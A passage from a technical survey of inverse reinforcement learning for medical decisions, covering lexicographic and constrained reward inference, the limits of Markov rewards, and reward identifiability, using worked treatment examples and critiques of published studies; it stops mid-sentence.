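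On a graph of the two scores, partial sedation lies below the straight line that joins the two extremes and passes through (5, 5). The Pareto front is non-convex there, meaning it dips inwards, and no weighted sum with non-negative weights ranks a point in the dip highest. The moderate dose in the earlier treatment example lies above the line between waiting and the high dose, so positive weights could explain choosing it.

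The points on the line are averages that a clinician could reach by choosing at random between heavy sedation and none. Giving half the patients heavy sedation and the other half none averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. If only averages matter, partial sedation is a mistake and the weighted sum is adequate. The argument for partial sedation is that each patient may prefer some relief and some alertness to a coin toss between the extremes. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores expresses this preference, because it is 4 for partial sedation and 0 for either extreme.

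### Objectives in order of priority

A lexicographic preference ranks the objectives and considers a lower one only when the higher ones do not settle the choice. Applied strictly, this rule lets a trivial difference on the top objective override all the lower ones. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) therefore allows the decision-maker to ignore small differences.

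In the treatment example, suppose a clinician puts avoiding harm first but ignores differences in harm of up to 3 points. The moderate dose does 2 points more harm than waiting, so the clinician compares the two on circulation and prefers the moderate dose. The high dose does 4 points more harm than the moderate dose, so the clinician rejects it.

The method learns from pairwise comparisons. For each reward rᵢ in the order of priority, the probability that option x is significantly better than option y is

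P(x better on i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)))

where εᵢ is the smallest difference that counts and αᵢ controls how consistent the choices are. The probability of indifference on rᵢ is whatever remains after subtracting the chances that x is better and that y is better. The overall probability of preferring x is then

P(x preferred) = Σᵢ P(x better on i) × P(indifferent on every reward above i)

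Gradient descent finds the rewards and thresholds that make the observed comparisons most likely. The analyst chooses the number of rewards, and the fit determines their content and order. Hüyük and colleagues argue that a few rewards are usually enough, since a lower-ranked reward matters only when all the higher-ranked ones leave a comparison undecided.

Thresholds can make preferences circular. If the clinician ignored differences in harm of up to 5 points, they would prefer the moderate dose to waiting and the high dose to the moderate dose, but waiting to the high dose. No single reward can produce such a cycle. Because the cycle leaves no best option among the three, the analyst needs a further rule to turn the comparisons into a policy.

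Hüyük and colleagues first tested the method on simulated chemotherapy, which shrinks a tumour but lowers the white blood cell count. The simulated clinicians' first priority was to keep the average count above 5, and their second was to minimise the tumour. They acted at random half the time. The method learned two ordered rewards from 1,000 comparisons of their treatment histories. The table compares these with two single-reward baselines, one learned from the same comparisons and the other from the demonstrations, using the Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir.

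| Method | Correctly predicted preferences | How often its policy beat the clinicians' |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | – | 55.7% |
| Single reward from demonstrations | 88.1% | 65.6% |
| Single reward from comparisons | 89.1% | 65.7% |
| Two ordered rewards | 92.4% | 71.5% |
| True optimal policy | – | 75.1% |

The ordered rewards did best, but a program generated the comparisons from the same lexicographic model that the method assumes. The advantage was smaller when a single reward generated the comparisons. In a direct contest, the policy from ordered rewards beat the policy from a single reward 69% of the time (±15 percentage points over five runs).

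The second example used real decisions about liver transplants in the United States. When a liver became available, the choice of recipient counted as a preference for that patient over everyone else on the waiting list. The data covered 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons. A statistical model estimated each patient's benefit, measured as extra days of life from the transplant, and need, measured by how soon the patient would die without one.

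In the single-reward model, one day of need was worth 1.6 days of benefit, whatever the size of the gap. The lexicographic model put need first, with a threshold of about 65 days. Below 60 days, benefit could compensate for need at a nearly constant rate, and above 65 days it could hardly compensate. This agrees with the actual system, in which livers go first to the sickest patients and clinicians may then decline an offer to wait for a more suitable organ.

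The model fitted by Hüyük and colleagues favours needier patients less strongly than they describe. They write that a gap in need of more than 65 days guarantees the liver to the needier patient, but when one patient's need is greater by 100 days and the other would gain 500 more days of life, the model favours the needier patient only 61% of the time. Each liver also supplies over 600 of the comparisons, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of comparisons. The priority belongs to the allocation system as a whole and may not describe any individual clinician's values.

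The transplant study shows that demonstrations can replace explicit comparisons when the record includes the rejected alternatives. The record can show that need comes first only if it includes cases in which a large benefit competed with a greater need. Otherwise, a heavy fixed weight on need would fit the record equally well.

### Limits on harm

A clinician may also pursue one objective only as far as a limit on another allows. Constrained reinforcement learning expresses this as maximising the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost below a bound κ. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the cost from demonstrations and usually takes the reward as given.

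In the treatment example, a clinician who maximises circulation and allows at most 3 points of harm per patient will choose the moderate dose. An observer can infer from this choice only that the limit is at least 2 points and less than 6. The usual mathematical definition instead limits average harm across patients. With an average limit of 3 points, the best policy gives 75% of patients the moderate dose and 25% the high dose. Average harm is then exactly 3 points, but patients given the high dose suffer 6.

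Some methods infer constraints from states that no expert visited, as in the work on experts with shared constraints. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, instead learn a cost from hospital records that can depend on a patient's whole history. The history matters because a safe dose can become dangerous if the change from the previous dose is too abrupt. Their method has four steps:

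1. Train a model on the records to predict both the clinicians' actions and the patients' responses.
2. Ask the model for treatment sequences with a very high reward, and treat these sequences as violations.
3. Train a cost function to be low on the recorded treatments and high on the generated ones.
4. Train a policy to maximise the reward while keeping this cost below a limit.

The second step makes the strong assumption, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge, that the recorded experts are optimal in both reward and safety. If they are not, an unusually high reward may come from better treatment rather than from breaking a safety rule, but the method would penalise it either way.

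The main test of the method was on sepsis treatment, using intensive-care records divided into four-hour periods. The policy chose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward came from a standard score of organ failure. The table shows how often each policy gave vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a level associated with higher mortality, and how often it changed the dose by more than that amount.

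| Policy | Dose above 0.75 | Change above 0.75 | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2.27% | 2.45% | – |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.44% | 21.00% | – |
| Hand-written cost | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Learned cost | 0% | 0% | 0.11 |

The learned cost eliminated the behaviour that Fang and colleagues wanted to prevent, and they consider the resulting policy less conservative than the one from the hand-written cost. But the policy never exceeds a dose of 0.11, even for the sickest patients, which is near the bottom of the typical range of 0.1 to 0.2. The physicians sometimes gave much more, so the learned limit is stricter than the one they followed.

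The evidence on survival is also weak. Fang and colleagues took equal numbers of patients who had lived and died, selected the half whose recorded doses were closest to the policy's recommendations, and calculated the percentage who survived. A policy unrelated to survival would score about 50%. The policy with the learned cost scored 60.0%, compared with 51.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But the same sequence model without a cost scored 58.9%, so most of the improvement came from the model rather than the inferred constraint. The measure can also favour low doses, because less severely ill patients tend to need less vasopressor and are more likely to survive.

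One estimate of the policy's value from past data ranked it best of ten policies, and another ranked it worst. The policy's highest vasopressor dose, 0.11, is also hard to reconcile with its typical distance from the physicians' doses, which was 1.13, compared with 0.32 for a policy that gave none. If both policies were measured on the same scale, a maximum dose of 0.11 could raise the distance from 0.32 to at most 0.43.

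The learned cost rose with organ failure, blood lactate and mortality. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the cost identifies unsafe treatment, but a cost that measured only how ill the patient was would show the same pattern. Records of similar patients who received different doses would be a better test.

Fang and colleagues also applied the method to mechanical ventilation, with 49 combinations of air pressure and oxygen concentration as the actions. They report that it avoided risky behaviour there too. The reward depended on survival and on changes in a severity score. The printed formula rewards an increase in that score, which would mean a sicker patient, but this is probably a misprint. If the actual reward contained the same error, the inferred constraint would be affected, because the cost has to account for whatever the reward leaves unexplained.

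### Weights that change with the patient's condition

A clinician's priorities can also shift during treatment. Suppose a clinician weights harm a quarter as much as benefit while a patient is in shock, and four times as much once the patient is stable. In the treatment example, this clinician gives the high dose during shock and waits afterwards. A single set of weights fitted to both periods would mix the two priorities, much as pooling two doctors did.

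If the record shows the patient's condition, an analyst can fit separate weights for each condition. If the weights change gradually with severity, the analyst can add an objective such as harm multiplied by severity, and the reward is still a weighted sum. However, the weights and scores enter the reward only as a product, so a change in the clinician's priorities can look the same as a change in how well they expect the drug to work.

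Sometimes the data do not include the cause of the change. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as hidden quantities that change with the situation. Its method, Dynamic Preference Inference, maintains a probability distribution over the weights, updates it from recent experience, and adjusts the policy to match. In simulated queues, mazes and continuous-control tasks with sudden changes in objectives, the method performed better after the changes than fixed weights did.

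Dynamic Preference Inference learns from the returns the agent receives on each objective rather than from an expert's record, so its results do not show that an analyst could recover a clinician's changing priorities. Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026), in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, train a model on observed choices, which are closer to a clinical record, to predict a distribution of preferences from the features of each situation. A distribution suits cautious planning better than a single estimate because a planner can prepare for the possibility that someone weighs harm unusually heavily.

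### What a single reward can express

Ordinary reward functions cannot express some of these preferences. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study scalar Markov rewards, which give one number for each action in each state. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, and consider rankings that depend only on the policies' expected total reward for each objective, J₁ to Jₖ. They prove that if a scalar Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking, so can a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards.

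The proof uses the occupancy measure ρ, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. The value of a policy under any Markov reward R is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) ρ(s, a)

which is linear in ρ, as is the total for each objective. If the ranking depends only on J₁ to Jₖ, two policies with the same totals must have the same value under R. Apart from a constant, the only linear functions of ρ with this property are weighted sums of the totals.

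No scalar Markov reward can therefore express a strict lexicographic ranking, a ranking by the worst-performing objective, or a ranking that maximises one objective once another passes a threshold. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as a threshold that every policy already meets. Skalse and Abate point out that most reward-learning algorithms fit a scalar Markov reward, so these algorithms are misspecified whenever such a reward cannot express the demonstrator's preferences.

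An analyst can still reproduce a particular policy despite this result. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for every other action makes the expert's policy optimal. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter definition because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex problem, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. A reward that merely restates the expert's actions also does little to help an analyst understand the expert.

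The theorem is also consistent with the clinician's preference for partial sedation. When there is only one decision, the lower of the two scores is an ordinary reward because it depends on the action taken, not on average totals. Over a longer treatment, the clinician may want to balance each patient's totals, so the best choice today depends on how much relief and alertness the patient has already had. A Markov reward can account for this only if the state includes those running totals.

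Skalse and Abate find similar limits for attitudes to risk. Someone may prefer a policy that reliably scores 5 points to one that scores 11 or nothing with equal probability. An analyst can model this caution by applying a concave function to the total reward, but generally cannot write another Markov reward whose total equals the result. Rewards are also poorly suited to goals about what remains possible, such as keeping a patient eligible for later surgery. An analyst can write a reward for such a goal in a known environment, but it may be wrong when the environment changes.

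### The cost of a more flexible model

A more flexible model can describe more kinds of expert, but it also allows more explanations of the same behaviour. The table compares three clinicians who all give the usual patient the moderate dose. The first weighs benefit and harm equally. The second puts harm first but ignores differences in harm of up to 3 points. The third maximises circulation within a harm limit of 3, or chooses the least harmful option if none meets the limit.

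| Patient | Equal weights | Harm first | Harm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual patient | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Failing kidneys: either dose does 4 times the harm | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Strong response: 3 times the benefit, twice the harm | Moderate | Wait | Wait |
| Severe illness: 4 extra points of harm under every option | Moderate | Moderate | Wait |

No number of records from the first two kinds of patient can distinguish the clinicians. Records of patients with a strong response distinguish equal weights from the other two rules, and records of patients with severe illness distinguish the harm limit from the other two. Weights that can change freely with the patient's condition would fit every column of the table, so they would explain any of these clinicians' choices but could not predict how a clinician would treat a new kind of patient.

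The sedation example has the same problem. Adding the lower score as a third objective removes the need for negative weights but leaves three unknown weights and only two equations. The weights (0, 0, 0.52), the weights (1, 1, 1.02), and the original negative weights with 0 for the new objective all reproduce the clinician's choices. The analyst has to rule out the negative weights using outside knowledge, for example that clinicians want to relieve pain.

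Fixed weights are still a sensible starting point because they are easier to contradict with data. If the fitted model gives an obvious benefit a negative weight, or predicts poorly for patients whose objectives conflict in unusual ways, the analyst has a reason to try one of the alternatives. There was good reason to try a lexicographic model in the liver study because the allocation rules already put need first. Without such knowledge, the analyst should check that the richer model also predicts choices it was not fitted to, especially where the two models' predictions differ.

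## Which rewards the same behaviour cannot tell apart

Both flexible models of preference and a plain weighted sum allow several explanations of the same choices. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the assumed kind would determine its value. Reward functions are usually not identifiable, because many of them produce exactly the same behaviour, and more records of that behaviour cannot distinguish them.

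The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour under a given behavioural model. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines the set separately for an optimal expert, for a soft-optimal expert and for the model that Ramachandran and Amir used, because each model links rewards to actions differently. If the expert follows none of these models, the set may not contain the true reward.

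### One decision, unlimited patients

A clinician who always gives the moderate dose weighs harm between ½ and 3 times as much as benefit. On a graph of the two weights, this range is a wedge that starts at the origin, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change which option is best. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fixes the scale by considering only non-negative rewards that add up to 1. Similarly, requiring the two weights to be non-negative and add up to 1 reduces the wedge to a line segment, on which the weight on benefit (circulation) runs from 0.25 to 0.67. Observing more patients treated in the same way would not narrow this range.

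With three options and a known level of randomness η, a soft-optimal clinician's choices determine both weights. But suppose the hospital never stocks the high dose. With η = 1, only one equation remains:

log(P(moderate) / P(wait)) = 6w₁ − 2w₂

For the clinician with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, this equals 2. The table shows three pairs of weights that fit the records perfectly and what each pair predicts if the high dose becomes available.

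| Weight on circulation | Weight on harm | 6w₁ − 2w₂ | Predicted use of the high dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 24% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2% |

An analyst who does not know η can still infer the ratio of the weights from choices among three options. From choices between two options, the analyst can infer only the sign of 6w₁ − 2w₂, and so only that harm counts for less than 3 times as much as benefit. The analyst could learn as much from a clinician who made no errors.

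### Immediate reward or future benefit

Longer treatments are also ambiguous because a clinician may choose a drug for its immediate effect or for the state it leads to. Suppose a clinician waits with 9% of patients, gives 67% the moderate dose and 24% the high dose. Either dose makes the patient stable by the next day, while waiting leaves the patient ill.

These choices fit immediate rewards of 0 for waiting, 2 for the moderate dose and 1 for the high dose, with no extra value on stability. They fit equally well if the immediate rewards are 0, 0 and −1, and having a stable patient tomorrow is worth 2 points more than having an ill one. The totals are 0, 2 and 1 either way. The two explanations give different predictions for patients who stay ill whatever the clinician does, because their disease resists the drug. Under the first explanation, 67% of these patients will still get the moderate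 dose. Under the second, the totals become 0, 0 and −1, and only 42% will get it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove exactly how far this ambiguity extends. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, with known transition probabilities, discount factor and η. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward that makes π soft-optimal and v its value function:

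r(s, a) = η log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where E is the average over the states that can follow action a in state s.

The proof works in both directions. A soft-optimal policy satisfies η log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]. Solving for r gives the formula with v = V, so every reward that produces π has this form. Conversely, start from any v and define r by the formula. If v is the value of the next state, then

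Q(s, a) = η log π(a|s) + v(s)

η log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/η) = v(s) + η log Σ π(a|s) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the soft value recursion, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, and the resulting policy is π. The analyst can therefore choose v freely and still reproduce the expert perfectly.

For example, a model with 100 states and 3 treatments has 300 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities provide only 200 independent numbers, so 100 rewards, one for each state, can be set to any value.

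Subtracting one compatible reward from another cancels the logarithm and leaves u(s) − γ E[u(s′)], where u is the difference between the two value functions. This term is the next-state average of the potential shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. By the theorem, it is the only ambiguity in the reward when the expert is soft-optimal and η is known. Economists call the same problem dynamic discrete choice, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

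An analyst can always get a unique answer by adding an assumption. Setting v to zero gives η log π, which for η = 1 is the function that AIRL's f converges to. Cao and colleagues note that assuming a constant value function means assuming that the expert ignores the future. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) instead adds a normalisation that selects one reward from the set. A common normalisation in economics sets the reward of one action to zero in every state. In a hospital that action might be waiting, but then a day of untreated shock would have the same immediate reward as a day of stable health. This rules out the possibility that clinicians value stability for its own sake, even though the records are consistent with it.

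### What other kinds of data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what unlimited data of various kinds would leave undetermined about the reward. The paper allows the reward to depend on the next state as well. This creates another ambiguity, called S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If a drug cures half the patients, a reward of 4 for a cure and −4 for a failure averages 0, so it produces the same behaviour as no reward at all.

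| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including shaping, rescaling and lower rewards for inferior actions |
| Soft-optimal policy, known η | Shaping and redistribution |
| Trajectories from a soft-optimal policy, known η | Shaping, redistribution and the rewards of transitions that no trajectory can reach |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories, with exponential errors | Shaping with equal potential in all initial states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
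| Comparisons of trajectory fragments, with exponential errors | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least the overall scale and the rewards of impossible transitions |

Comparing fragments removes the shaping ambiguity because shaping adds γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) to the total reward of an n-step fragment. Adding a shaping term can therefore reverse the ranking of two fragments that end in different states. Over an infinite trajectory, the term for the last state vanishes.

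To use this result, a hospital would have to ask clinicians to compare short periods of care by the reward within each period alone. Clinicians would probably find it hard to ignore the patient's prognosis at the end of the period, and the ambiguity would return if they considered it. The result also requires clinicians' errors to have exactly the assumed form, because the frequency of errors shows how much better one period is than another.

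Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the analyst only wants an optimal policy for the same environment. Skalse and colleagues identify error-free comparisons as the exception, because these comparisons give only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough to decide whether a risk is worth taking.

The ambiguity matters much more in a new environment. If the drug in the example cures 75% of a new group of patients, the reward of 4 or −4 averages 2, while the zero reward still averages 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities change, redistribution can give that action any average reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stresses that rewards that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. Fixing the objectives in advance limits the problem, because the analyst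 has already decided how to score each result.

### Weights on known objectives

The theorem of Cao and colleagues concerns unrestricted rewards, but a condition for known objectives follows from it by deduction. Two weight vectors w and w′ produce the same soft-optimal behaviour if and only if, for some function u of the state,

(w − w′)·φ(s, a) = u(s) − γ E[u(s′)]

for every action in every state. In other words, the difference between the weights, applied to the objectives, has to be a shaping term. With 100 states, 3 treatments and 2 objectives, this gives 300 equations in 102 unknowns, so usually only identical weights satisfy it. Known objectives therefore tend to remove most of the ambiguity.

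Severity scores are an important exception. Let σ(s) be a score that rises as a patient gets sicker, and suppose one objective is the discounted fall in the score, σ(s) − γσ(s′). Over T steps, the intermediate scores cancel:

Σ γᵗ(σ(sₜ) − γσ(sₜ₊₁)) = σ(s₀) − γᵀσ(s_T)

If treatment continues indefinitely, the last term shrinks to zero and the total equals the patient's initial score, which the clinician cannot change. A clinician who gives this objective a weight of 100 therefore acts the same as one who gives it no weight. The weight cannot be recovered from any amount of data, and a large estimate could come entirely from the starting values of the fitting procedure.

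In a finite episode, the final score still counts. With γ = 0.9, a patient whose score goes from 10 to 6, 8 and then 4 has a total of 7.08. So does a patient whose score goes from 10 to 3, 2 and then 4, although that patient was much less ill in between. Only choices that affect the final score can therefore tell us about the weight. More generally, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour in a finite problem determines the reward except for shaping terms whose potential is zero after the last step, and changes that affect only states and actions the expert never reaches.

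The final score may provide little information in practice. If a hospital discharges patients only when their score reaches zero, and every episode ends in discharge, the weight is again impossible to recover. In a stay of 50 steps with γ = 0.9, discounting reduces the final score to about 0.5% of its original value.

A reward may instead use the plain change σ(s) − σ(s′) while still discounting later rewards. The plain change equals the discounted fall minus (1 − γ)σ(s′), so it acts as a small penalty for being ill at each step. In a continuing problem with γ = 0.99, a weight of 10 on the plain change produces the same behaviour as a penalty of 0.1 per point on the next score. If the analyst includes both the plain change and the next score as objectives, the data determine only one combination of their weights.

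The effect on a recovered policy is less serious. Shaping based on the actual next state preserves optimal behaviour under any transition probabilities, as long as γ stays the same. If treatment had no end, an analyst could safely compute a new policy using the wrong weight on the discounted fall, but that weight would not show how much clinicians value improvement.

### When the objectives are learned too

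If a program learns both the objectives and their weights, the weights lose their meaning. Take any invertible matrix M and replace the objectives φ by Mφ. Replacing the weights w by the inverse transpose of M times w leaves the total reward unchanged:

(M⁻ᵀw)·(Mφ) = w·φ

This makes the learned weights hard to interpret. In the treatment example, a program could learn circulation and harm as its two objectives, or it could equally well learn harm and a net effect, defined as circulation plus harm. With the second pair, the clinician whose weights were 0.5 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.5 on the net effect and 0 on harm. The reward for the moderate dose is still 0.5 × 4 + 0 × (−2) = 2. Depending on which objectives the program learned, the same clinician seems either to care about harm as much as circulation or not to care about it separately at all.

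To avoid this, the analyst has to tie each objective to something outside the demonstrations. A hospital could define harm by a laboratory measure of kidney injury, or train the harm objective on its own labels. Mu and colleagues instead fix the objectives by asking a teacher to compare trajectories under stated weights. The recovered weights still depend on the units, so if the hospital measures harm on a scale with twice as many points, the weight on harm halves.

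### Watching the expert under other conditions

Observing the expert in a second environment can separate immediate rewards from future ones. In the example of stable and ill patients, the two explanations predict different treatment of patients with resistant disease, so records of those patients would help show which explanation is right.

Cao and colleagues generalise this to two experts who share a reward and a known η but face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. Writing the reward formula for each expert and setting the two equal gives one equation for each state and action. The unknowns are the two experts' values for each state, so 100 states and 3 treatments give 300 equations in 200 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the value functions, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. The surplus equations also help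 check whether the experts share a reward, because the equations will usually have no solution if their rewards differ.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. They combine the transition probabilities of both environments into one matrix and prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. On a grid of 100 squares, changing the share of random moves from 40% to 20% was enough to identify the reward up to a constant, and so was changing only the discount factor.

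Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for exogenous variables, such as a patient's age, whose changes depend only on their own past values. A reward for treating younger patients raises the total reward by an amount no treatment can affect, so the experts' treatment choices cannot reveal it. For the same reason, an error in this part of the reward would not affect the choice of treatment.

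An analyst who wants a policy for a new environment may therefore need less than the full reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with the observed experts gives the right policy in a new environment if and only if observing an expert there would not further narrow the set of compatible rewards. They tested this on a grid where random wind pushed the agent. Observing four experts under different wind patterns did not identify the reward, and observing more would not have helped, but the recovered reward still produced the right policy under a new wind pattern.

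In Rolland and colleagues' model of a firm's investment decisions, which had 400 states, identifying an unrestricted reward required a rank of 799, but two environments gave only 552. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known objectives (sales, existing capital and investment), the same two environments determined the weights exactly. Their simulated experts were soft-optimal and the transition probabilities were known, so the result shows what is possible in principle.

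A hospital would need records from two settings where clinicians have the same goals but the available treatments, or their effects, differ. Two hospitals may differ in this way, but their clinicians may also weigh harm differently. It is safer to follow the same clinicians through a change, such as a drug shortage or a newly licensed dose, and Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert as the environment changes. The first use of the high dose would distinguish between the three pairs of weights that fitted the records without it. Using two discount factors is less practical because the analyst would need to know how far ahead each clinician looks, which hospitals do not record.

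The analyst also has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can make a matrix appear to have a higher rank than it does. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix to pass the test by a margin that depends on the estimation error. For a model with 100 states, 3 treatments, γ = 0.99 and a margin of 0.1, their bounds require about 26 million samples for 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, but it suggests that real records may often be too few to confirm that two environments differ enough.

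### Assuming a simpler reward

The analyst can restrict the kinds of reward allowed instead of collecting more data. AIRL, for example, assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues find that the original conditions for this to work are imprecise about the role of actions. If only one treatment were available, all the states could be linked as the conditions require, but the expert would make no choices from which to infer the reward.

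Their exact test is whether any non-constant function of the state has the same expected value tomorrow under every treatment. If one does, a reward on states is not identifiable. Age is such a function, because no treatment changes how old the patient will be tomorrow. The assumption that the reward depends only on the state does have the advantage that the records can contradict it, since most policies are not soft-optimal for any such reward.

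If treatment has a fixed length and the reward stays the same throughout, one expert may be enough. A course of chemotherapy with a fixed number of cycles fits the first condition better than an intensive-care stay, whose length depends on the patient. Fewer steps remain near the end of treatment, so comparing early and late choices helps separate immediate from future rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant in this setting if different treatment sequences take patients through sufficiently varied states and the analyst knows the value of each final state. But to know those values, the analyst must already know how much survival and lasting harm count, which is much of what the inference was meant to discover.

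Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that can change at every step, which makes the ambiguity much larger. One of their methods assumes that changes are rare and looks for the reward with the fewest switches. It works backwards from the end of the episode, finds the longest final period that a single constant reward can explain, then starts a new period and repeats. Shehab and colleagues prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time.

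The method would suit clinicians who change their priorities abruptly at a known stage of treatment. However, it places the switches at the same step for everyone, whereas patients recover from shock at different times, so the analyst would first have to align the records by clinical stage. Several constant rewards may also explain the same period, and the algorithm returns only one.

Shehab and colleagues' other method looks for the smallest number of objectives that can explain the policy, allowing their weights to change over time. Finding the exact minimum is hard in general, so they solve an easier approximation. The objectives are not known in advance, so the remixing problem remains. An analyst might learn that two objectives are enough to explain the choices, but not that they are benefit and harm. Clinicians may also have more objectives than the simplest explanation needs.

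### Choosing one reward from the set

When no further data or assumptions are available, the analyst can choose a reward from the feasible set by a stated rule. Lazzati and Metelli criticise methods that pick an arbitrary reward from the set, since its predictions in a new environment may be wrong. Planning for the worst-case reward is safer but can be too cautious. They prefer the policy with the smallest average loss over the set. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, this is also the best policy for the set's average reward, or centroid.

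The average depends on how the analyst weights the members of the set. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even a uniform distribution over all rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others before the analyst sees any data. The same problem can arise when the objectives are known. If the two weights in the treatment example add up to 1 and every split is equally likely, the moderate dose has a 42% chance of being best, the high dose 33% and waiting 25%.

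Lazzati and Metelli remove the bias by limiting the size of the values and advantages instead of the rewards. This gives every relevant policy an equal share of the total, and the centroids have simple formulas. For a soft-optimal expert, the centroid is log π(a|s), after rescaling. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the centroid in the states the expert visits is 1 for that action and 0 for the others.

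These formulas suit hospital data because they need only the recorded choices, not a simulator or transition probabilities. The amount of data needed depends heavily on the behavioural model. Suppose there are 100 states, and the rarest occurs in 1% of trajectories. For an expert who never varies, the guarantee requires about 760 trajectories of at least 100 steps each. For a soft-optimal expert who chooses among 3 treatments, each with a probability of at least 9%, the worst-case bound for estimating every reward to within 0.1 is about 180 million trajectories.

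The centroid's main drawback is that it rewards whatever the expert did. Because it averages over every possible explanation of the expert's behaviour, it captures little about the expert's purpose beyond the recorded choices. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a grid where the new environment reversed every direction, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policy largely repeated the expert's original actions.

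Averaging is more useful when the objectives are known, because the feasible set is much smaller. For the clinician who always gives the moderate dose, the weights at the centre of the range give waiting the highest score for the patient whose kidneys are failing. Waiting also has the smallest worst-case loss. Across all the weights that fit the clinician's choices, it scores at most 1.3 points below the best option, compared with up to 4.5 for the moderate dose and 16 for the high dose.

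## Experts who err, and records that omit what they saw

The feasible reward set is certain to contain an expert's true reward only if the assumed behavioural model matches how the expert chooses. When the two don't match, which is called misspecification, more records can make an analyst more certain of a false answer.

Suppose the clinician in the treatment example weights circulation and harm at 0.5 each but believes that the drug does half the harm it really does. To this clinician, waiting is worth 0 and both doses are worth 2.5, so the clinician waits with 4% of patients and gives each dose to 48%. An analyst who uses the real harm scores would solve

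log(0.480 / 0.039) = 2.5 = 6w₁ − 2w₂

log(0.480 / 0.039) = 2.5 = 8w₁ − 6w₂

and find weights of 0.5 on circulation and 0.25 on harm. The fitted model reproduces the choices exactly. With 10,000 patients, the 95% interval for the weight on harm would run from about 0.23 to 0.27, nowhere near the true value of 0.5.

A policy computed from these weights repeats the clinician's mistake. With the real weights and the real harm, the moderate dose is 1 point better than the high dose, but with the recovered weights the two are equal. If the clinician always underestimates the harm by half, records of other kinds of patient won't help either, because halving the estimated harm and halving its weight lead to the same choices for everyone. The analyst would have to ask clinicians how much harm they expect the drug to do.

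### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this problem. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The analyst observes only the policy. For any reward, some planner produces that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. The table gives five explanations of a clinician who always gives the moderate dose.

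| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Choose the best option | Weights of 0.5 on circulation and harm |
| Choose the worst option | Weights of −0.5 on circulation and harm |
| Give the moderate dose whatever the reward is | 0 for every option |
| Choose the highest immediate reward | 1 for the moderate dose, 0 for the others |
| Choose the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the moderate dose, 0 for the others |

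Observing an expert in other environments can remove much of the ambiguity that remains under a correct model, but it cannot distinguish between the first two rows, because someone who maximises a reward and someone who minimises its negative act identically in every environment. A wrong choice can also lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

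Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they argue that this preference does not help:

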